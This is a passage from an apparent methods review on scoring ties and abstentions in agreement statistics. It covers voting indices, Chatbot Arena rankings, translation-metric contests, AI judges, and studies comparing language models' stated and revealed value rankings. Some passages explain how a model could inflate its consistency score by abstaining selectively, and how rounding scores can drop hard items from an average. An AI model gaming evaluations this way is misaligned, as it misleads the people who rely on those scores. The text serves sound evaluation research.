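Political scientists face the same choice when they measure how similarly legislators or countries vote. The Rice index of party unity divides the difference between a party's yes and no votes by their sum, so it ignores abstentions. For the European Parliament, Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland use an agreement index that counts abstention as a third option. It takes the number of members who chose the most common option, subtracts half the number who chose the other two, and divides by the total. If 50 members of a group vote yes and 50 abstain, the Rice index is 1 and the agreement index is 0.25. If the other 50 vote no instead, the Rice index drops to 0, but the agreement index stays at 0.25 because it treats abstaining the same as voting no.

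Arend Lijphart's 1963 index for the UN General Assembly gives half credit when one country abstains and the other votes yes or no. In an invented example with 100 votes per pair, one pair of countries agrees on 70 votes, opposes each other on 5, and has 25 one-sided abstentions. Another pair agrees on 80, opposes each other on 15, and has 5 one-sided abstentions. Both pairs score 82.5%.

| Treatment | Pair with 25 abstentions | Pair with 5 abstentions |
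|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 93% | 84% |
| Half credit | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Separate category | 70% | 80% |

The treatment of abstentions alone determines which pair is more alike. Half credit is reasonable if an abstention is a mild form of opposition, as it often is when a government doesn't want to vote against an ally. It is less reasonable when somebody recorded an absent delegation as abstaining.

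### Reporting agreement with coverage

*Coverage* is the share of items on which both answers are decisive. It is 40 percent in the 100 conflicts, and "85 percent agreement at 40 percent coverage" is a much weaker claim than "85 percent agreement". The bounds follow from these two numbers. The lower bound is their product, 34 percent, and the upper bound adds the 60 percent of items that lack a decisive pair, which gives 94 percent.

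Reporting whether the model abstains on the same conflicts in both formats also helps. Here it chooses in both or abstains in both on 65 items. Since it abstains on 50 questions and 35 dilemmas, chance would produce 50 such items, so κ for the decision to abstain is 0.30. κ for the choice itself, on items where the model chooses in both formats, is 0.70. The value of 0.38 from treating abstention as a category combines the two. Someone who relies on the model's statements would want them separate, because a model that usually does what it says but often declines to say calls for different precautions from one that often does the opposite of what it says.

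If a report omits coverage, a model can raise its score by abstaining selectively. Once abstentions are deleted, agreement is the number of matches divided by the number of items left, so dropping an item raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is below the current average. A model at 85 percent agreement would therefore raise its expected score by abstaining on an item where its answers would match 80 percent of the time. Even without any intent to raise the score, caution on hard questions has the same effect, and training that rewarded agreement among decisive answers would too.

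Other ways of scoring abstentions create different incentives. If abstention counts as a category, a model that abstains on everything scores 100 percent. If abstaining in only one format earns half credit, a model can raise its expected score by doing so whenever its chance of a match is below half. Giving no credit removes the reward for abstaining, but it penalizes a model for saying "it depends" when the answer does depend on the details.

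Comparisons between models need the most care because deletion can leave each model scored on different conflicts. Suppose a second model gives decisive answers in both formats on 95 of the same 100 conflicts and matches on 76 of them. After deletion it scores 80 percent, below the first model's 85. But its agreement over all 100 conflicts must be between 76 and 81 percent, while the first model's could be anywhere from 34 to 94. If the second model matches on 37 of the 40 conflicts that the first one answered, it scores higher than the first model on those conflicts, and the first model's higher overall score came from answering an easier set. Comparing models only on the conflicts they all answered is fairer, but with a dozen models few such conflicts may remain, and they will tend to be the easy ones.

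## Re-scoring the same data: model rankings, translation metrics and AI judges

Researchers can measure how much a scoring rule matters by applying different rules to the same answers, so that any difference in the results must come from the rule. They have done this with votes on chatbots, programs that grade translations, and AI judges. Most of the answers in these datasets are choices between two options, often ending in a tie, which makes them similar to answers from evaluations that compare a model's statements with its choices. The datasets don't make that comparison themselves.

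### Human votes on chatbots

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer or call a tie. The site's leaderboard rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot i a score s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

The difference between two chatbots' scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first one wins, so a difference of 0.4 means it has a 60 percent chance of winning. Because each chatbot has only one score, the win rates in two matchups determine the third. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, both odds are 1.5 to 1. A must then beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent of the time.

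The model has no outcome for a tie. Researchers can drop ties, count each one as half a win for both sides, or use Davidson's extension from 1970, which adds a third outcome. With d for the difference between the two scores, the probabilities of a win for i, a tie and a win for j have the proportions

e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2)

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. If ν is 1 and the scores are equal, a win, a tie and a loss each have a probability of one third. If the score difference d rises to 2, i wins 67 percent of the votes, ties 24 percent and loses 9 percent. The odds of a win against a loss are the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, but ties also carry information about the scores, because they are most likely when the scores are equal.

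In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ask whether one score per chatbot is enough to predict votes between two closely related chatbots. Two versions of the same chatbot behave similarly in most ways, so votes between them depend on the few details in which they differ. The better version may win more often than the scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3 percent.

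To measure the effect, they multiply the difference between two scores by a factor k, which is 1 for unrelated chatbots. At a k of 1.37, a matchup that the scores put at 70 percent becomes 76 percent. They estimated k from 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024, for three degrees of relatedness and under several treatments of ties:

| Treatment of ties | Versions of one model | Sizes of one generation | Other models from one lab |
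|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson's model, all ties | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Davidson's model, plain ties only | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Every estimate is above 1, so the finding that people judge related chatbots more decisively holds however ties are treated. The treatment of ties does change the size of the effect, especially for versions. At 1.19, the 70 percent matchup becomes 73 percent instead of 76. Bakshi and colleagues also restricted the votes to English or to code, reweighted the prompts and dropped each model's first weeks on the site. The estimate for versions stayed at or above 1.32 in all of these checks.

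The estimate drops under half-wins mostly because related chatbots tie more often, not because their decisive votes are less one-sided. Suppose a share t of the votes are ties, and the stronger chatbot wins a share p of the rest. Half-wins reduce its lead over 50 percent from p − ½ to (1 − t)(p − ½), and in a close matchup the log-odds shrink in about the same proportion. Voters called a tie in 44 percent of votes between versions and 35 percent of votes between unrelated chatbots, so half-wins shrink the log-odds to about 56 percent of their size for versions and 65 percent for unrelated chatbots. Multiplying 1.37 by 56/65 gives 1.18, close to the reported 1.19. The same calculation for sizes, which tied in 43 percent of votes, gives the reported 1.10.

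Davidson's model separates those two facts by giving related chatbots their own tendency to tie, which was 1.40 times as high for versions as for unrelated pairs. But the estimate for versions depends on which ties are included. Arena visitors can vote for a plain tie or mark both answers as bad. Davidson's model treats any tie as a sign that two chatbots are close, but a "both bad" vote may only mean that the question was hard, which could explain why adding those votes changes the result. The estimate also comes from only 17 pairs of versions. When Bakshi and colleagues resampled whole model families, the 95 percent interval around 1.37 ran from 1.20 to 1.76.

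Re-scoring alone has no outside standard for judging which of these estimates is best, but votes held out from fitting can provide one. On held-out votes, plain Bradley–Terry scores put the odds between related chatbots about 9 percent too close to even. A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved that error and predicted the votes better, mostly because it modelled ties. The leaderboard order barely changed, so the treatment of ties matters little for finding which chatbots are near the top, but it does matter to a lab estimating how often its new version beats the old one.

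### Why ties matter most in close contests

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) drops ties because they don't favor either side, and treats the decisive votes as the best case for detecting a difference. Lee measures the *preference margin* δ, the winner's share of decisive votes minus one half. A 90 percent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent significance level requires about 2.63/δ² decisive votes. Among 34 pairs of Arena chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, six had a margin of 10 percentage points or less. The median margin of those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 decisive votes to detect.

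Lee also checked other ways of coding ties. Ties were concentrated in the close matchups, and counting them reduced the margins and raised the number of votes needed, although the general conclusions stayed the same. An invented example shows what that concentration does:

| | Winner's share of decisive votes | Ties | Margin, ties dropped | Margin, half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close matchup | 55% | 45% | 5 points | 2.75 points |
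| Clear matchup | 80% | 20% | 30 points | 24 points |

Dropping ties nearly doubles the margin in the close matchup but increases it by only a quarter in the clear one. Whether this exaggerates the margins depends on the question. If a company wants to know how often users will prefer its new chatbot, it should count the users who saw no difference. If it wants to know which chatbot users favor when they have a preference, the decisive votes are the right data.

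Counting ties as half-wins shrinks the margin without reducing the evidence. With a 10-point margin, a researcher needs 263 decisive votes, or about 440 votes in total if 40 percent are ties. Half-wins lower the margin to 6 points. Lee's formula then gives 731 votes, which is too many because the formula assumes that every vote is a win or a loss, and scores vary less when ties count as half-wins. Correcting for this gives about 440 again.

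Counting ties as half-wins also can't reverse the result of a single matchup, since the side with more wins stays ahead. That helps explain why chatbot rankings are stable when the chatbots are compared with many of the same opponents. The same holds for values in a consistency evaluation. If a model chooses privacy over care 30 times, chooses care 20 times and abstains 50 times, privacy wins whether abstentions are dropped or counted as half-wins, but the estimated strength of the preference is 60 percent in the first case and 55 percent in the second.

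### How a translation contest changed its statistic

The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) has long run a yearly contest for *metrics*, programs that score translation quality. The organizers compare each metric's scores with human raters' scores. For single sentences, they have mostly used a version of Kendall's τ, and Deutsch and colleagues list how that version changed over time. In the table, T_m is the number of pairs of translations that the metric tied but the human raters did not. The last column uses an invented example of 100 pairs that the human raters put in order, of which the metric orders 50 correctly, orders 10 incorrectly and ties 40.

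| Years | Formula | Effect of a tie by the metric | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | (P − Q − T_m) / (P + Q + T_m) | Counts as an error | 0 |
| 2013 | (P − Q) / (P + Q) | Drops out | 0.67 |
| 2014–2016 | (P − Q) / (P + Q + T_m) | Counts as neither right nor wrong | 0.40 |
| 2021–2022 | τ-b | Lowers the score less than an error | 0.52 |

The 2013 version is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, and the one after it is a form of Somers' D. A metric with the same scores could look useless under the 2012 version and good under the 2013 version. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) dates the switch to τ-b to 2022 instead of 2021.

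The three versions before τ-b also left out every pair that the human raters had tied, so a metric got no credit for giving equal scores to two equally good translations. This was reasonable at first, because the organizers didn't want to penalize a metric for small differences between translations that people had scored the same, and for some years the human scores came from crowdworkers and were not very reliable. Since 2020, expert translators have marked individual errors instead, and two translations with no errors now rightly get the same score. In the 2022 data for English to German, 53 percent of the pairs were tied, and 40 percent were tied because both translations were free of errors. The share of ties was 42 percent for Chinese to English and 44 percent for English to Russian.

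Meanwhile some metrics had begun to produce many ties of their own. Metric-X, the best entry in the 2022 contest, tied fewer than 1 percent of the English–German pairs. MaTESe, which looks for errors in the text and adds them up, tied 72 percent, and GEMBA-GPT-4, which asks the language model GPT-4 for a score, tied 70 percent. Deutsch and colleagues scored 17 metrics, along with a dummy that gives every translation the same score, under three statistics. These are some of the results, with ranks in parentheses:

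| Metric | τ-b | The 2010 version | Pair accuracy after tie calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.605 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.594 (3) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (4) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.573 (6) |
| Same score for everything | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.534 (18) |

GEMBA-GPT-4 ranked first or fifteenth depending on the statistic. Adding noise could have greatly improved its score under the 2010 version of the statistic. That version counted every tie as an error, but a random guess would be right half the time, so breaking MaTESe's ties at random raised its score from −0.46 to about 0.15. A statistic that gives a higher score for guesses than for genuine ties is a poor choice for evaluating language models, which may also be indifferent between two options.

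### Raising a correlation by making it undefined

The first-place rankings under τ-b were suspect for a different reason. WMT calculated τ-b separately for each source sentence, over about 15 translations, and averaged the results. If a metric gave all the translations of a sentence the same score, τ-b was undefined and the sentence was left out of that metric's average. MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296 and MaTESe 0.281, which reversed their order.

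Deutsch and colleagues then showed that a contestant could use this deliberately. They rounded Metric-X's scores by sorting them into a small number of equally wide bins. Rounding adds no information about the translations, but when all the translations of a sentence had similar scores, they could fall into the same bin, and the sentence dropped out of the average. The sentences that dropped out tended to be the hard ones. As the bins became wider, fewer sentences remained and the average correlation rose by a large margin.

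There was no sign of cheating, and the problem can arise without it. Suppose two language models have the same underlying priorities, but one rates values from 1 to 100 and the other uses only "important" and "very important". If a researcher averages τ-b over topics, it will be undefined on more topics for the second model, whose average will cover only the topics where values differed enough to get different labels.

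### Tie calibration

Pair accuracy, the share of pairs on which two lists agree, is always defined, but it is unfair to metrics that score on a fine scale. If people tie 53 percent of the pairs, a metric that never produces a tie can be right on at most 47 percent, while a dummy metric that gives every translation the same score is right on 53 percent.

Deutsch and colleagues correct for this with *tie calibration*. The method looks for a threshold ε and treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than that:

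1. List the differences between the metric's scores for all pairs of translations.
2. Try each difference as the threshold, and calculate pair accuracy with the resulting ties.
3. Keep the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

Suppose a metric scores four translations 0.90, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.78, and a human rater considers the first three equally good and the last one worse. With no tie threshold, the metric is right on three of the six pairs, the ones that include the last translation. If score differences of up to 0.08 count as ties, the metric correctly ties the first translation with the second and the second with the third, but wrongly ties the third with the fourth, so it is right on four pairs. At a threshold of 0.12, every pair is tied, and the metric is right only on the three pairs that exclude the last translation.

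After calibration, the ranking in the table above no longer depends on whether a metric produces ties, and MaTESe and GEMBA-GPT-4 rank fourth and sixth. But the scores fall in a narrow range. Calibration can always set the threshold high enough to tie every pair, so no metric can score below the dummy's 0.534, and the best scored only 0.605. Much of the credit also comes from correctly predicted ties. At almost every threshold, COMET-22 was better at predicting which pairs people would tie than at ordering the rest.

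The threshold depends on the data. When Deutsch and colleagues chose it for the metric BLEURT-20 on one year's English–German data and applied it to another year's, accuracy changed by about 2 percent, which is about the size of the gap between first and third place. For Chinese to English, the threshold didn't transfer at all, probably because the share of tied pairs had risen from 23 to 41 percent between the two years. They therefore recommend calibrating the threshold on the test data, but say they know of no way to prove that their method is fairer.

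Calibrating on the test data is defensible in a contest, where every metric gets the same advantage and the human scores are the standard, but it would be a mistake in a consistency evaluation. If a model rates all its values as equally important, calibration would make the threshold wide enough to tie all the revealed scores too, and the model would get a perfect score whatever it chose in the dilemmas. A researcher who wants to treat small differences in revealed scores as ties should set the threshold without using the stated scores, for instance from the noise in repeated measurements.

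Another way to deal with ties is to average the scores before comparing them. Kocmi and Federmann, who built GEMBA, found that GPT-4 gave 83 percent of the sentences a score of 90, 95 or 100. On single sentences, its τ-b matched Metric-X's for English to German, at 0.36, and was lower for the other two language pairs. But when they averaged each translation system's scores, which left no ties, GPT-4 ordered 89.8 percent of system pairs correctly, against 85.0 percent for Metric-X. A judge that almost always gives a 95 can still rank systems well if better systems get that score more often. Averaging over hundreds of questions could likewise reveal an order among the values of a model that rates most of them "very important", but it wouldn't show that any one answer is a good guide to what the model will do.

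### AI judges and the 85 percent

Developers often use a language model to compare two chatbot answers because human judging is slow and expensive. Much of the early confidence in this practice comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which tested GPT-4 and some older models. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them, and then GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time, more often than people agreed with each other (81 percent).

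Both figures leave out ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66 percent of 1,343 votes for the first question, and people agreed with each other on 63 percent. Part of the difference comes from chance, because two judges answering at random agree a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. The uniform-chance coefficient corrects for this, but GPT-4's score still rises from 0.49 to 0.70 when ties are left out. The rest of the difference comes from dropping the 484 votes in which GPT-4, the human voter or both called a tie, leaving 859 of the 1,343. Judging from the paper's rounded figures, GPT-4 and the human voters agreed on only about a third of the dropped votes.

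Including ties also makes the comparison with people less clear. On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time when ties were excluded, while people agreed with each other 82 percent of the time. With ties included, the rates were 66 and 67 percent. Under either rule, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

Some of the ties in this study were not judgments that two answers were equally good. Each AI judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed. If it chose whichever answer came first both times, or last both times, the researchers recorded a tie. That is a sensible precaution, but it means that leaving out ties also leaves out the cases where the judge contradicted itself. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65 percent of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46 percent and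 Claude-v1 on 24 percent. The effect on the scores is visible in about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena:

| Judge | Agreement with people, ties included | Ties excluded | Share of votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 and Claude by about 10 points when ties count and by 3 or 4 points when they don't, and the order of GPT-3.5 and Claude reverses. The paper concludes that the weaker judges also do well when they commit to an answer. That is true, but a developer who reads only the middle column might pick one of them without knowing that it gives a usable verdict much less often. Forced-choice evaluations of values that present each question in both orders have the same problem, because coding a flipped answer as a tie and then deleting the ties removes the evidence that the model had no stable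 preference.

Newer judges can have the opposite problem and rarely declare ties. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1 as a judge, which declared a tie in only 4.25 percent of single-turn conversations, with a method that breaks answers down into the facts they should contain. GPT-4.1 matched the human winner more often (2,298 cases against 1,862), but it also picked the human loser more often (1,102 against 817). Among cases where both the method and the person chose a side, the fact-based method agreed with the person slightly more often, 69.5 percent of the time against 67.6. Which method looks better depends on whether declaring a tie when the person chose a winner is as bad as picking the loser.

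Sometimes the choice of statistic hardly affects how judges rank. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI judges, first by how strongly their scores correlated with people's and then by Cohen's κ. GPT-4.5 was 4th on correlation and 5th on κ, GPT-4.1 was 9th and 7th, and the open model gpt-oss-20b was 20th on both. The choice had a larger effect on which judges passed. Of the 36 judges with a correlation of at least 0.80, nine failed to reach the top tier on κ. Being consistently harsher than people lowers a judge's κ but not its correlation.

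### Selecting every reasonable answer

In all these cases the researchers knew when a judge had called a tie. If the format allows only one answer, they may not know that a second answer was possible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which more than one rating is reasonable, such as deciding whether an ambiguous comment is toxic. It compares the usual forced choice with a format that asks raters to select every answer they consider reasonable.

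The two formats can rank judges differently. In an invented example, people think a comment could reasonably be called toxic or not toxic, but they pick "not toxic" when they have to choose. Judge A also accepts both answers but picks "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge B accepts only "not toxic". In the forced-choice format, judge B matches people and judge A doesn't, even though judge A accepts the same answers as people do.

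Re-scoring the forced answers cannot correct this, because they do not contain the missing information. Suppose 30 percent of people pick "toxic" and 70 percent pick "not toxic". Anywhere from none to all of the 70 percent may have thought that "toxic" was reasonable too, so the share of people who would accept "toxic" lies somewhere between 30 and 100 percent. Suppose also that a website hides any comment that at least half of its raters could reasonably call toxic. With the same forced answers, the comment stays up if nobody in the larger group accepts "toxic", but the website hides it if 30 percent of that group do, because the total is then 51 percent.

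Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks to see how well the judge with the best agreement score would do practical work, such as filtering content or estimating how common a problem is. Judges selected by the standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31 percent worse than judges selected with the "every reasonable answer" ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version with eight models, gives more detail on how this happens. The judges differed widely in how they resolved unclear cases. When rating the fluency of summaries, a judge that had picked the negative answer had an estimated 10 to 53 percent chance of also accepting the positive one, depending on the model. On that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common forced-choice statistic, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the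 least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the best Cohen's κ was the right choice.

The 31 percent is a worst case and is partly based on simulation. The existing datasets contained only forced choices by people, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this rate over the range they had measured in the AI judges. The experiments show that forced choice can lead to a bad selection if people resolve unclear cases differently from the judges, but they don't measure how often people do so.

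For existing data, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample and using them to estimate how raters choose one answer when several seem reasonable. In the earlier version's experiments, 100 such items were enough to select judges almost as good as those chosen with complete information. Selection was easier than it would be in practice because the simulated raters all resolved unclear cases at the same rate within each task. Real raters may vary from item to item, in which case a sample of 100 would give a rougher correction.

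## Experiments that let models answer "equal" or "it depends"

To learn whether forced choices hide indifference or indecision, researchers have to ask the questions again with options such as "equal" or "it depends". Survey researchers have done this with people for decades but still disagree about what a neutral answer means.

### "No opinion" options in surveys of people

If a survey asks people whether they support or oppose a tax they have never heard of, some will guess. A "no opinion" option could remove those guesses. It could also tempt people who have opinions to skip the effort of working them out, which survey researchers call *satisficing*.

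Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, examined nine experiments from three household surveys. The least educated respondents were the most likely to choose the no-opinion option. Offering it reduced the number of answers without improving the quality of those that remained. Many survey organizations now leave it out.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, surveyed 4,810 American adults online. Everyone saw the same eight policy questions and could skip any of them, but a random half also saw a "don't know" option. People who didn't see that option left only 10 of 19,240 questions blank. In the other half, 15 percent of responses were "don't know" or blank, and 38.5 percent of people chose "don't know" on the estate tax. One participant who first said "don't know" and later had to choose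 called the second answer "forced and therefore invalid".

The two theories predict different results among the people who still pick a side. Random guesses pull results toward a 50–50 split, so removing them should make the results more lopsided. If the option mainly removes people who have ordinary opinions but don't want to make the effort, the split should stay the same. On average, the results became 1 percentage point more lopsided, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). But among the people who knew least about politics, the split moved by 10 points on the estate tax and 7 on abortion, while the split among the best informed hardly changed on either.

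The option therefore had little effect on overall opinion but a larger one on comparisons between groups. On abortion and infrastructure, it changed whether the least or the best informed group was more supportive. The option could similarly change how an AI evaluation ranks models if some models have many more settled preferences than others.

### LitmusValues with forced choices

In May 2025, Chiu and colleagues used LitmusValues to compare the stated and revealed value rankings of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the stated rankings, they presented each pair of the 16 values in both orders and in five wordings, such as "Which is more important to uphold", for a total of 1,200 questions. The revealed rankings came from 3,000 dilemmas. Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th in the abstract questions and first in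 the dilemmas. If there are no ties, this gap alone lowers ρ by 0.25.

Chiu and colleagues concluded that asking these models about their values is a poor way to predict their choices in risky situations. The results make a strong positive correlation between the models' statements and choices unlikely for values in general. They don't show a negative correlation, because with 16 values, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

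Vague value names don't explain the mismatch. When Chiu and colleagues added definitions to the questions, the new stated rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.976 for GPT-4o and 0.991 for Claude. Inconsistent answers don't explain it either. Krippendorff's α across the five wordings was 0.629 for GPT-4o and 0.550 for Claude, and pooling the wordings should make the stated rankings more reliable than these values indicate.

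The revealed rankings were even more consistent, with an α of 0.692 for GPT-4o and 0.762 for Claude across five common settings, such as healthcare. Chiu and colleagues take this as evidence that choices are more reliable than self-reports. But the revealed rankings may be more consistent partly because they use more data. Each wording had only 240 questions, while the five settings averaged at least 333 dilemmas each, and most dilemmas test several values at once.

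### The same values with neutral options

Mahajan and colleagues tested 24 models in January 2026 with three combinations of answer formats.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Spearman's ρ between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models |
| Expanded | Forced | Markedly higher |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, ρ rose from about 0.2 in the first combination to about 0.7 in the second.

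On the abstract questions, the models chose a neutral option 48.2 to 100 percent of the time. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "it depends", while Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" in about 70 percent of cases. In the dilemmas, the 8B versions of Mistral 3 gave neutral answers almost every time, while the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models usually did not. The comparison of correlations excludes models with a neutrality rate above 99 percent.

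Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to neutral options filtering out weak preferences, so that the stated ranking contains only strong ones. They attribute the later drop to neutral answers in the dilemmas, which leave too few decisive choices for a stable ranking.

### How many answers are left

The 1,200 abstract questions compare each value with each of the 15 others 10 times, which gives 150 comparisons per value. The table shows how many of these remain after neutral answers are removed. The last column is calculated as if the answers were independent.

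| Neutrality rate | Decisive answers in total | Per value | Per pair of values | Standard error of a win rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,200 | 150 | 10 | 4 points |
| 48.2% | 622 | 78 | 5 | 6 points |
| 90% | 120 | 15 | 1 | 13 points |
| 99% | 12 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 41 points |

At 90 percent neutrality, each value has 15 decisive comparisons, or about one per opponent. Two values with win rates of 60 and 45 percent could easily swap places if the model answered a few questions differently. A model just below the 99 percent cut-off would have about 12 decisive answers across all 16 values. If these fell on pairs at random, about three values would have no decisive answers.

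Mahajan and colleagues say their rankings are very stable because the models give the same answers on every run, but slightly different questions might produce a different ranking.

### Why the correlation rose

Filtering out weak preferences probably explains part of the rise in correlation, but removing random guesses alone is unlikely to raise it from 0.2 to 0.7. Suppose win rates among the decisive answers have a standard deviation of 24 points across the values, and forcing a choice turns every neutral answer into a coin flip. If half the answers are neutral, the standard deviation falls to 12 points, still three times the standard error. A correlation of 0.70 would then drop only to about 0.68 by the attenuation formula. If 90 percent are neutral, the standard deviation falls to 2.4 points and the correlation to about 0.40.

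The forced answers would probably have to be biased in a consistent direction for the figure to fall to 0.2, unless Llama 3.1 405B was a lucky example. A habit of picking the value that sounds more admirable could lower it that far, but a habit of picking the first option would cancel out because every pair appears in both orders.

The rise might also come from a change in how the questions are worded. The LitmusValues questions ask which value is more important, or which one the model acts on "in practice". The expanded questions all describe a conflict, as in "When these two values are in tension, which should generally take priority?" Dilemmas are conflicts too, so this wording could raise the correlation even without neutral options. Mahajan and colleagues say their forced baseline reproduces the LitmusValues protocol, and they print only the expanded versions of their abstract questions,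 so the two conditions may differ in wording as well as in answer options. Elkjær and Wlezien avoided this problem by changing only the "don't know" option.

Two more runs would distinguish between the explanations, one with the conflict wording and only two options, and one with the original wording and all four. Researchers could also take the forced answers and drop the pairs of values on which the model was neutral in the expanded format. If ρ then rises to about 0.7, filtering is enough to explain the result. If it stays near 0.2, the new format must have changed the answers that remained. Mahajan and colleagues have published their models' responses, so this second check might not need new data.

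### What deletion does to the ranking

Mahajan and colleagues delete neutral answers because they expect that keeping them would create widespread ties, but for some models deletion creates the ties. A model might have a strict order over all 16 values but pick a side only when two values are at least eight places apart, and otherwise answer "equal". It would be neutral on 84 of the 120 pairs, or 70 percent. The top eight values would win every decisive comparison and the bottom eight would lose every one, so after deletion all the win rates would be either 100 or 0 percent, and the order within each half would be lost.

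If each neutral answer counts as half a win instead, the top value scores 11.5 out of 15, the second scores 11, and so on down to 3.5 for the last. This recovers the model's full order, but it would not help with a model that answers "equal" to everything.

Deletion can also put values in the wrong order, because each value's win rate then covers a different set of opponents. Suppose care loses to truthfulness and privacy, and the model answers "it depends" when comparing care with each of the other 13 values. Care's win rate is 0 percent, so it ranks below creativity, which wins 1 of its 14 decisive comparisons, or 7 percent. Such errors can raise or lower ρ, depending on where the values rank in the dilemmas.

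### Why the correlation fell to zero

In the third format, the dilemmas also offered neutral options, and the revealed ranking lost most of its data. Out of 3,000 dilemmas, a model that gives neutral answers 90 percent of the time picks a side in 300, and one that does so 99 percent of the time picks a side in 30. A value that appears in none of those decided dilemmas keeps its starting Elo rating and ends up somewhere in the middle of the ranking, even though the model's choices provide no evidence about it.

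The dilemmas in which a model picks an action are probably also unusual. A model that is free to abstain tends to choose when one action is clearly better, perhaps because the other is illegal or endangers someone. Every value attached to the better action then gets a win, even if it had little to do with the choice.

Even if the two rankings were unrelated, about half the models would have negative correlations, and with only 16 values a few might reach −0.4. Results from the third format are therefore not good evidence that models act against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues themselves call the correlation an unreliable summary in this case.

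### Models that answer "it depends" both times

Suppose a model answers "it depends" to 95 percent of the abstract questions and 95 percent of the dilemmas. Its rankings then come from the remaining 60 questions and 150 dilemmas, and if it answered those haphazardly, the expected ρ is zero. But if a researcher pairs each question with a dilemma and counts abstention as an answer, the responses will agree in at least 90 percent of pairs. ρ measures whether the model has the same order of priorities in both formats, while the agreement rate measures whether it gives the same kind of answer.

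Giving the same kind of answer twice isn't always a sign of consistency. A model that answers "it depends" in the abstract implies that the details of a case would settle the matter, and a dilemma provides details. A model with a rule such as "privacy, unless someone is in danger" should abstain on the abstract question but choose in most of the dilemmas. A second "it depends" means either that the dilemma left out the relevant detail or that the model has no such rule. But a model that can't decide between the two values would be consistent if it abstained both times.

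To find out whether there is a rule, a researcher could ask the model what its answer depends on and then change that detail in the dilemmas. If the model's answer is danger, adding danger should change its choice. ρ isn't suited to this test because a conditional rule doesn't put the values in a fixed order.

Models may also use neutral answers to avoid a subject. Wang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website, and let each model choose which one to answer. All 20 tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgment. This avoidance resembles satisficing in people, although training is a more likely cause than effort.

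### Giving a model its own ranking as instructions

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap between statements and choices by *steering*. They put each model's stated ranking from the expanded questions in its instructions for the dilemmas. They told the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action and choose the action whose value ranked higher.

Steering raised ρ modestly for a few models, such as Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but lowered it for many others, including all the Claude models. Mahajan and colleagues see this as part of a pattern, since Liu and colleagues had earlier found that steering improved alignment by about 23 percent with three values but only about 4 percent with six.

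Treating this as a test of whether models follow their stated values has two problems. For a model that answered "it depends" to 90 percent of the questions, the ranking in the instructions came from only the other 10 percent. The instructions also gave that model a strict order of 16 values, even though most of its answers gave no order.

The scoring also doesn't match the instructions. The rule depends only on the highest-ranked value on each side, but the Elo calculation counts a win for every value that supports the chosen action. If creativity often supports the same action as truthfulness, a model that puts truthfulness first will give creativity many wins too. A model that follows the rule perfectly could therefore have a ρ well below 1. Counting how often the model chose the action the rule required would be more informative.

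### Capability, with two correlations and two p-values

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether more capable models were more consistent, using the 16 models that had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability.

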